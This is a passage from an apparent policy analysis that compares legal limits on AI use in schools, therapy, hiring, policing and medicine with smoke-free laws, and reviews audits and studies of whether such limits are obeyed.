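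General-purpose models complicate this further. If a software firm turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm takes on the seller's duties. The chatbot's developer must normally help by providing technical documents, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the smaller firm with the duties but without the information it needs to carry them out. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests this is a bad way to divide responsibility, though the Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

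The Commission can add new uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight areas. A chatbot that people use as a friend does not fit easily into any of them. In the Commission's review, most member states saw no need to change the bans or the high-risk list, largely because they had too little experience with them.

### Sixteen more months

Companies were due to start complying with the Annex III duties on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, it moved the date to August 2028.

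The main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. A company that follows the official standards can presume it is obeying the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many countries had also not appointed regulators. The lawmakers argued that the added costs of keeping the original date would have outweighed the benefits.

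The Commission had proposed starting the duties six months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states removed the link to readiness and made December 2027 the fixed start date. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the remaining standards are late again, they will face a deadline without them, as they did in the summer of 2026.

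Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have reduced those demands instead of postponing them. A job applicant might make the opposite complaint, because software may reject them in 2027 without the seller or the employer having met any of the Annex III duties.

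A less conspicuous clause exempts products already on sale. A company that has sold even one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Products meant for public authorities, such as police forces, must comply by August 2030. Postponing the requirements therefore also gave companies sixteen more months to launch exempt products. A similar smoke-free law would exempt every bar that opened before it took effect, until the owner refurbished the bar.

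Developers update AI products far more often than landlords refurbish bars, so many of the exemptions may not last long. But the clause also gives a company a reason to leave a flawed design alone, since changing it could end the exemption. The missing standards justified some delay, but they are not a good reason for a tool that goes on sale in November 2027 to remain exempt in 2032.

### Keeping chatbots from pupils

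School authorities have begun to regulate pupils' own use of AI, which the AI Act leaves out. The largest such rule in the United States is in New York City. For the 2026–27 school year, schools there may not let pupils use software with generative AI, which writes text or makes images, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

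There are exceptions for assistive technology that pupils with disabilities need and for pupils who are learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five pilots, under a teacher's supervision and with strict time limits. Students can use one of the tools, a maths coach called Edia, for up to 20 minutes a week in class, but not for homework.

Teachers in New York may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a year or graduates. These rules are stricter than the EU's even for AI used on pupils. The EU's AI Act will let schools mark essays with AI from December 2027 if the school and the seller meet its duties for high-risk systems.

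Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had not seen a study showing that AI helps pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). This puts the burden of proof on supporters of AI in schools, whereas in the smoking debate campaigners had to show that secondhand smoke did harm. Mamdani's standard seems fair for schools, because they choose their teaching materials and would not buy a textbook just because nobody had proved it harmful.

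But a moratorium does not produce the missing evidence. In April 2027, a panel of parents, teachers, students and others will recommend what to do next. By then the city may know how using five tools for a few minutes a week affected some teenagers, but it will know very little about whether AI helps or harms eight-year-olds.

Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026, three months before New York's announcement, Stan reports. Los Angeles has restricted it too, so the two largest American school districts now limit pupils' use (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles used to let pupils aged 13 and over use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship. The district told Wickham (2026, *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*) that it had restricted access since the start of the school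 year while it reviewed its safeguards.

A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 2370, requires the instructor responsible for a community college course to be a person with the usual qualifications. A college may give that instructor AI tools but may not put a chatbot in charge of the class. The law protects instructors' jobs as much as it protects students, and it doesn't limit what students do with AI.

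### Seven states and the word "therapy"

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025 and the others in 2026. Moen's list from two weeks earlier has six states. It omits Colorado and Maine and includes Utah, which requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human but does not ban them. The lists differ partly because these laws do different things.

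Illinois passed the best-known of these laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. Under the act, companies and individuals "may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" unless a licensed professional conducts them. Because a chatbot cannot hold a licence, companies cannot sell chatbots as therapists.

The Act also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI:

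| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Letting AI make therapeutic decisions by itself |
| Keeping records | Letting AI conduct therapy with a client |
| Analysing anonymised data | Using AI's treatment plans without reviewing them |
| Organising referrals | Using AI to detect a client's emotions |

The examples of permitted tasks come from a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. When these tasks involve a client's information, the client must give informed consent, according to Ceriotti and Fowler's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. The state's licensing department investigates violations and can impose a civil penalty after a hearing, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Both therapists and companies can be liable for up to $10,000 per violation.

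Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, mainly bars companies from telling Nevadans that their AI can provide professional mental health care. It also forbids public schools to use AI in place of counsellors and psychologists for pupils' mental health, so it protects a setting as well as a profession. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, as in Illinois.

These laws are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. The Illinois Act exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. If someone tells an ordinary chatbot about a panic attack, and its developer has never advertised it as a therapist, the developer can argue that it offered no therapy. A court might disagree if the chatbot went on to diagnose and treat the user for weeks. Still, the law applies more clearly to specialised therapy apps, whose makers may have worked hardest on safety, than to the general chatbots that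 many people use instead.

California has considered a similar law, Senate Bill 903. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Supporters warned that, without safeguards, chatbots could give false information and mishandle crises, and Padilla said the bill would stop AI from replacing licensed professionals. According to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026), associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors backed it. Their members know a good deal about the dangers and also stand to lose work to chatbots.

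Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that a bill requiring a clinician to check each AI tool used for intake and screening would make patients wait longer, because every county in California is short of mental health workers. The industry has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but the shortage is real, and smoke-free laws carried no comparable risk. Smokers could still smoke outside, whereas a patient who loses access to a chatbot may get no help at all. How much that matters depends on whether chatbots help people in distress or make them worse, which may differ between mild anxiety and thoughts of suicide.

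### Companion chatbots and children

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were to start in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to software, protect children and respond when a user is in crisis. Several also forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals, which addresses some of the cases that therapy laws miss.

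Most of these laws apply only to chatbots with human-like features, so it is open to dispute whether they cover general-purpose products, which can act as both tutor and confidant. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. Tobacco companies used a similar tactic when they backed weak state laws.

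New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or is in a relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery, send sexually explicit messages or encourage secrecy. From 1 January 2027 the state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and a court could order the developer to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

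Justine Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of these categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". For example, an AI maths tutor that tells a ten-year-old "great question" is flattering the child a little. Developers also have to work out which users are children, and a cautious developer might check everyone's age or make the chatbot less friendly to all users.

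The EU's ninth banned practice, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also concerns what a product can do. It covers AI that makes realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A company may not sell a system designed to make such images, or an ordinary image generator that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble to the EU's amendment, developers may still build the underlying ability to make and alter images, so the ban is not a full restriction on development. However, a developer can obey it only by changing the product or controlling access to it.

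### Utah's 250 prescriptions

Utah is permitting AI in medicine in stages. In January 2026 the state's Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If these go well, the AI handles later renewals by itself and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the system. Utah can run such experiments because a state office may relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product.

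This arrangement lets the state see how the AI performs before removing the doctor, which neither the Illinois ban nor New York's moratorium allows. But 250 cases can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because an AI with that error rate has a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious mistakes. The later referrals and any patient complaints therefore matter at least as much as the initial review.

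Renewals also suit this approach because a physician can judge fairly quickly from the patient's record whether the AI was right. Reviewing a therapy chatbot would take longer, since the harm might build up over months of conversation. New York City's high-school pilots started small, like Utah's, but the city approved the five tools while it was still working out how to evaluate them.

### What each rule attaches to

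The rules restrict AI by place, profession, type of decision, age group or product feature, and some combine two of these.

| Rule | Attaches to | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on emotion recognition | Place | The seller, and the employer or school |
| EU ban on live facial recognition | Place | The police force |
| New York City's school moratorium | Place and age group | Schools and their contractors |
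| Norway's primary-school ban | Place and age group | Presumably the schools |
| California's college instructor rule | Profession | The college |
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | Profession | The therapist or the company |
| EU Annex III duties | Decision, in most cases | The seller and the organisation using the system |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Decision | The company |
| New York's companion-chatbot law | Age group and product feature | The developer |
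| EU ban on AI-made sexual images | Product feature | A seller without safeguards, or an organisation that makes the images on purpose |

Rules tied to a place are the closest to smoke-free laws, and like those laws they apply only inside that place. A New York pupil who is barred from using a chatbot at school can open one on the bus home. Rules tied to a profession work well on people who could lose a licence, such as therapists, but less well on companies that deny practising the profession. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers hiring software wherever the employer runs it, but rejected applicants may never learn that software was used and so may not know they have anything to complain about.

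Hardly any of these laws punish the person using the AI. England's smoke-free law fines the smoker as well as the manager, but New York City's moratorium is a rule for schools, and a patient in Illinois who confides in a chatbot breaks no law. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Lawmakers have good reasons for this, since few people want to fine a lonely teenager for talking to a chatbot. But it means that a rule about AI use at home can bind only the company behind the product.

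New York's companion-chatbot law can cover a child's chatbot use at home, which the city's school moratorium can't, because the law is enforced against the chatbot's developer and service. But there may be no developer to sue or service to shut down if a teenager runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

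## Audits and case reports: are limits on AI use obeyed?

Nobody has a compliance figure for any limit on AI use that is comparable to the 98% that English inspectors recorded for smoke-free premises. Reporters, students, auditors and economists have each looked at one or two limits, and they counted different things.

Audits and case reports show four ways a limit on AI use can fail. Police officers who were not allowed to run face searches asked other forces to run them. Italians who lost access to ChatGPT looked for ways to appear to be abroad. Employers in New York decided that the city's hiring law did not cover their software, and the agency in charge of that law hardly checked whether employers were complying.

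### Five searches in San Francisco, thirteen in Austin

Police mostly use face recognition to identify people in pictures. An officer uploads a still from a security camera, and the software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with stored photographs such as mugshots, and returns the closest matches. A wrong match can lead police to jail an innocent person. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using the technology in a public-lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man police wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

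In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, though private companies may still use it. The ordinance makes it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019).

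Five years later the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had used other agencies to run facial recognition searches. According to the Post's figures, as quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, San Francisco's police had asked for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since that city's ban in 2020, and some appear to have produced matches. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that a regional intelligence centre and the police in nearby Daly City carried out searches for San Francisco.

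The San Francisco count comes from a summary the police department gave the board of supervisors. For Austin, the Post relied on public records requests and documents from unnamed sources. Both counts are minimums, since an officer who phones a friend in another force may leave no record. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the Post that police were "using it but not saying they are using it".

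In San Francisco these requests look like plain breaches, because the ordinance covers information from face recognition as well as the software. Officials elsewhere have interpreted their bans more loosely. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), a police spokesman in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said officers could use a result as evidence if it came from another law enforcement agency. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought results from private businesses were acceptable too, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the city's law had no such exceptions. In Boston, an aide to the councillor who wrote the ban confirmed that the police might have access to face recognition through other agencies.

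Officers may soon have less need to ask a neighbouring police force for help. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a federal plan to give local police the app that immigration agents use. A city can forbid its own officers to use the app, but it can't forbid federal agents working alongside them to use it.

New York's police, who have no such ban, ran more than 22,000 face searches between 2016 and 2019, according to a campaign page, Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would have run more than 2,000 over a similar period. The five known requests are a tiny fraction of that, and a hundred would be too, if the true count was twenty times higher. SFist's *Report SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban by just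 farming requests out* (2024) raised the possibility that the whole ban had been a sham, which seems too harsh given these numbers.

But the ban may have done little to keep the number low. According to MIT Technology Review, San Francisco's police were not using face recognition when the city passed the ban, so officers only had to not start. SFist also reports that in March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets police fly drones with face recognition.

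### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 38/50, or 0.76. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

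*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early attempt to check whether employers obeyed. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students, working for extra credit, acted as job seekers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

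Of the 267 employers, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The researchers declined to call this a compliance rate because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it. If only those 14 employers used a covered tool, every covered employer had published an audit. If half of the 267 did, about one in ten had. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report does not show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law. Some notices may also have reached applicants by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs.

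The trouble starts with the law's definition. It covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement, and the city's rules recognise only three ways of doing that:

- the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone
- the employer gives the score more weight than any other factor
- the employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two firms buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40%, while the other weights them equally. Only the first has to publish an audit. Applicants can't see the weights, and each firm decides how to describe its own, so an employer may only have to change a sentence in its hiring policy to avoid the law.

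When Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, emailed the employers in the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its kind of software.

Employers who knew they were covered also had a reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day per violation, but publishing a poor impact ratio could help someone bring a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. So the public reports probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

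The number of reports has grown slowly since then. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports, still very few for a city the size of New York.

### One problem or seventeen?

The students could not demand documents. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, was better placed, and in December 2025 published an audit of how the city enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit.

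The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waits for complaints before it acts. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring software. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The staff also reviewed 32 companies' published audits that the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

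The consultants Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department never looked into why it received so few complaints. The likely reasons are that rejected applicants may not know software was involved, and that those who do still have to get their complaints through the helpline.

The 17 problems came from companies that had published an audit, presumably among the more cooperative ones. The sample did not include employers who had decided that the law did not apply to them. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it says it will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could also help with the definition, since an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can judge how much the score counts.

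New York City also knows little about the AI that its own agencies use. It relies on them to report their own tools, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a separate audit. The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI or reporting it more honestly, and self-reports can't show which.

### Italy without ChatGPT

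On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide. It argued that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Although the authority acted against a developer, the effect on Italians was like that of a ban on using AI in a particular place.

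Some Italians looked for a way round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through a computer somewhere else, so the person appears to be in, say, Switzerland. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used trends in other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. Searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a free network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. These entry points are harder for websites to detect than the ordinary ones, whose use did not measurably change.

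This search data is good evidence that evasion rose, but it doesn't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT. Google's scale is relative, so a rise of 52 points does not mean that half of Italians searched for a VPN, and a person who searches for one may never install it.

The effect on people's work is harder to establish. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publicly records their daily activity. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure measures only releases of finished software, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing software on a given day dropped by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader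 measures of output showed no significant change.

The 2024 paper replaced that version and dropped the headline finding. It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians became about a third less likely to close a reported problem on a given day. Users with newer accounts became 8 to 9% more likely to produce something, though this result was only borderline significant statistically. Project owners also accepted more of these users' changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise.

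Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block, and by about 15% among users with the newest accounts. The length of the studies can't fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only a few days and could have missed slower effects, but they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. The results are so sensitive to such choices that relying on either figure would be unwise.

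Bonabi and colleagues also argue that VPNs did not distort their result, because it was similar in the first week, before many people would have started using them. This is unconvincing because Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. Still, evasion would make the block look less disruptive than it was. If the 6.4% fall is real, many programmers must have lost access. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines, so the block probably worked better in offices than at home.

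Programmers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code, which stayed available in Italy. Output fell by about 5% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two declines as similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is within the margin of error, but switching would also have led to a smaller decline in the languages Copilot fully supported.

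### Invented cases in court

Judges have tried to limit careless use of AI in their courtrooms. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. At about the same time Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges issued their own rules.

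Invented cases kept appearing in court filings. By the autumn of 2025, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, held more than 500 court decisions that dealt with them. Many involved people who were representing themselves and may never have heard of the rules.

This total is a poor measure of the share of lawyers who comply. It includes only the cases that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, out of millions of filings, and it rises when more people use AI or when judges look harder. Comparing courts that have certification rules with similar courts that don't would be more useful.

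False citations should be easier to detect than violations in hiring, because the opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has good reason to expose a false one. None of the four failures fits these cases well. The lawyers were in the place the rule covered, nobody disputed the definition, and somebody did check. Many of the lawyers probably broke the rule because they trusted the chatbot and were short of time.

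### School networks and pupils' phones

Before its 2026 moratorium, New York City had already tried once to keep ChatGPT out of its schools. It blocked the chatbot on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the block that May. Pupils with phones could easily get around it.

Surveys show how much chatbot use schools cannot control. In the autumn of 2024, 26% of teenagers told the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of a year earlier. By the autumn of 2025, about two-thirds said they used chatbots for some purpose. The figures are self-reported and include pupils whose schools allow or even encourage chatbots, so they do not measure how many were breaking a rule.

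It is too early to judge New York's moratorium, which is in its first school year. Because the moratorium ends after eighth grade, the city could use an inexpensive anonymous survey to compare how much eighth and ninth graders use chatbots at home, both in New York and in a city without such a rule. Unusually low home use among New York's eighth graders would suggest norm spillover, while unusually high home use would suggest displacement. The survey would have to cover home use because questions about the classroom alone would not detect either effect.

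### Limits that seem to have held

Milwaukee's police no longer use face recognition, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026). The department imposed the ban itself and can discipline officers who ignore it, which probably helps. The ban doesn't undo earlier uses of the technology, and cases that involved it are still going through the courts. It is also too early to be sure that officers will keep obeying the ban. Nobody has audited it yet, and San Francisco's ban was five years old when the Post reported on the outside searches.

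Local Law 144 also changed what some employers did, despite weak enforcement. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found other employers who had backed away from the tools. They could read applications themselves instead, which avoided the cost of an audit and the risk of publishing a bad result. For these employers, a law meant to make them disclose how their tools performed worked more like a ban.

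The Italian authority had only one company to deal with, OpenAI, which wanted its Italian users back and responded within a month. The employers and the Milwaukee police were also identifiable organisations with something to lose, unlike a pupil at home or a programmer with a VPN.

### What the researchers did not count

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether people obeyed. Lawmakers wanted to prevent particular harms, and measuring those would have required different data.

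| Limit | Who looked | What they counted | What would measure the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bans on face recognition | The Washington Post | Searches obtained through other agencies | Wrongful arrests |
| Local Law 144, employers | *Null Compliance* | Audit reports and notices online | Hiring rates by race and sex, before and after the law |
| Local Law 144, enforcement | The state comptroller | Misrouted calls and overlooked problems | The same hiring rates |
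| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues | Programmers' output; the first team also counted VPN searches and Tor users | Misuse of personal data |
| Court rules on AI | Charlotin | Decisions about invented citations | Wrong rulings and costs to the other side |
| School limits on chatbots | Pew | Teenagers who say they use chatbots | What pupils learn |

Some of these harms would be very hard to measure. By April 2026, the ACLU knew of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, according to a headline that Ban the Scan lists. The true number is surely higher. But with so few known cases, most cities would record none in a given year with or without a ban, so comparing them would be even less informative than the 24 heart attacks in Helena.

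*Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. Thousands of people apply for jobs in New York every day, which should make the effect easier to measure, but the law created no central collection of audits and does not require employers to report how applicants fare when people decide without software. Employers who gave up their tools may have replaced a biased program with a more biased recruiter.

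The two Italian studies are the only ones here that measure an effect on people's lives, namely how the block harmed programmers. Neither team examined whether the block protected anyone's personal data, which was the authority's reason for imposing it.

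## Surveys and experiments on social disapproval of smoking and of AI use

Social disapproval can influence people in places that no inspector visits, such as a pupil's bedroom or a programmer's home office. But someone who fears disapproval may carry on in secret instead of stopping. Researchers can often detect secret smoking, because secret smokers still buy cigarettes and have cotinine in their blood. Using a chatbot leaves no trace in the body, so the best evidence on disapproval of AI comes from experiments in which the researchers decide who can see what.

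### How much tax is disapproval worth?

Alamar and Glantz (2006), in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, estimated how much disapproval reduces smoking. They built an index of disapproval from survey answers about where smoking should be allowed. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to compare the effect of disapproval on smoking with that of cigarette prices.

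A 1% rise in the index went with about the same percentage fall in cigarette consumption as a 1% rise in price, and the two effects were independent. Alamar and Glantz calculated that consumption would fall by 15% if the average person's views came closer to those of Californians, the same fall they would expect from an extra $1.17 of cigarette tax.

The similarity of the elasticities depends on how the index is scored, so it means less than it seems to. A change in public opinion that moves the index from 50 to 51 raises it by 2%. If Alamar and Glantz had added 50 points to every score, the same change would have raised the index by 1%, from 100 to 101, and the elasticity would have doubled. The comparison with California avoids this problem because it uses a real difference in opinion.

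The conversion into tax looks reasonable too. According to *Tobacco smoking*, a research review, people typically buy 4% fewer cigarettes when the price rises by 10%. At that rate, a 15% fall would require a 37.5% price rise. A tax of $1.17 would raise the price by that much if a pack cost $3.12, which is plausible for the United States in the early 2000s. But this checks only the arithmetic, not whether a change in opinion would make people smoke less.

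A team at UC San Diego led by David Strong published a much longer record in June 2026. The team analysed surveys from 1992 to 2022 that asked 1.5 million people across all 50 states whether to allow smoking in places such as hospitals, bars, playgrounds and casinos. Support for restrictions rose steadily, especially for indoor public places. States with more support had lower smoking rates.

Both studies measure opinions about where people should smoke, which is not quite the same as disapproval of smoking. A smoker may want smoke-free restaurants because smoke spoils the food.

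### Did opinions change before smoking did?

Support for restrictions would rise as smoking declined even if disapproval had no effect. In an invented example, 90% of nonsmokers and 40% of smokers want smoke-free bars. If a quarter of adults smoke, total support is 77.5%. If a tax then cuts smoking to 10%, support rises to 85%, although opinion within each group is the same. A tax could therefore produce the pattern the San Diego team found.

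A decline in smoking is unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion. California banned smoking in bars in 1998. Just after the law took effect, 17.3% of the owners and staff of stand-alone bars said they preferred a smoke-free workplace, and by 2002 50.9% did. A rise of 34 percentage points in four years is probably too large to be explained by people quitting, so working under the law probably changed their minds. But California had campaigned before the ban, with advertisements in which bar workers told their stories. Because opinion helped to bring about the law, which then changed opinion, researchers can't easily credit either one with the decline in smoking.

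Comparing smokers with other smokers avoids part of this problem. In California's annual surveys of adults between 1997 and 2007, smokers with the strongest views against secondhand smoke had about 1.7 times the odds of having tried to quit in the past year as those with the weakest. However, the attempts came before the interviews, and trying to quit may itself lead smokers to favour smoke-free places.

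Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, asked 1,348 Australian smokers whether family and friends disapproved of their smoking and whether they felt embarrassed to be smokers, then interviewed them again a week later. Smokers who reported stronger norms against smoking took more steps towards quitting. Disapproval was measured first, which is consistent with it leading to quitting, but smokers who already plan to quit may feel more embarrassed until they do.

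*Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* covers daily smokers in four countries during a period when laws got stricter and smoking declined. The smokers' norms did not change in step, and the researchers questioned whether denormalization is a valid approach to tobacco control. But disapproval may have led the smokers who minded it most to quit, so that the daily smokers left in 2015 were the ones who minded it least.

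### Campaigns, bans and taxes

Researchers can also test whether norms matter by comparing policies that work through norms with policies that don't. In *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions*, Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 476 studies of how tobacco policies affect smoking. This review is separate from Akter's 2023 work on heart and lung disease.

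A network meta-analysis can compare policies that no study has compared directly. If taxes cut smoking by four percentage points compared with no new policy, and campaigns cut it by three, researchers can infer that taxes cut it by one point more than campaigns do. The inference fails if the two sets of studies come from very different places, for example if governments mostly raised taxes where smoking was already falling.

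Anti-smoking campaigns, health warnings and tax increases did most to help people quit. The network analysis found that smoking bans, campaigns and tax increases reduced the share of people who smoke. These three policies were also associated with lower tobacco consumption and sales. Sales matter because smokers who merely hid the habit would have kept buying cigarettes.

Smoking bans reduced the share of smokers but were not among the best policies for quitting. Bans may mainly stop young people from starting, or the studies of quitting and the studies of smoking rates may have covered different countries. The reduction in smoking is also hard to reconcile with Frazer and colleagues' Cochrane review, which found inconsistent evidence that bans reduce smoking. *Tobacco smoking* likewise reports that researchers could not detect an effect in France but saw an apparent decline in England. The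 larger review suggests that bans have some effect on smoking, though probably a modest one that varies between countries.

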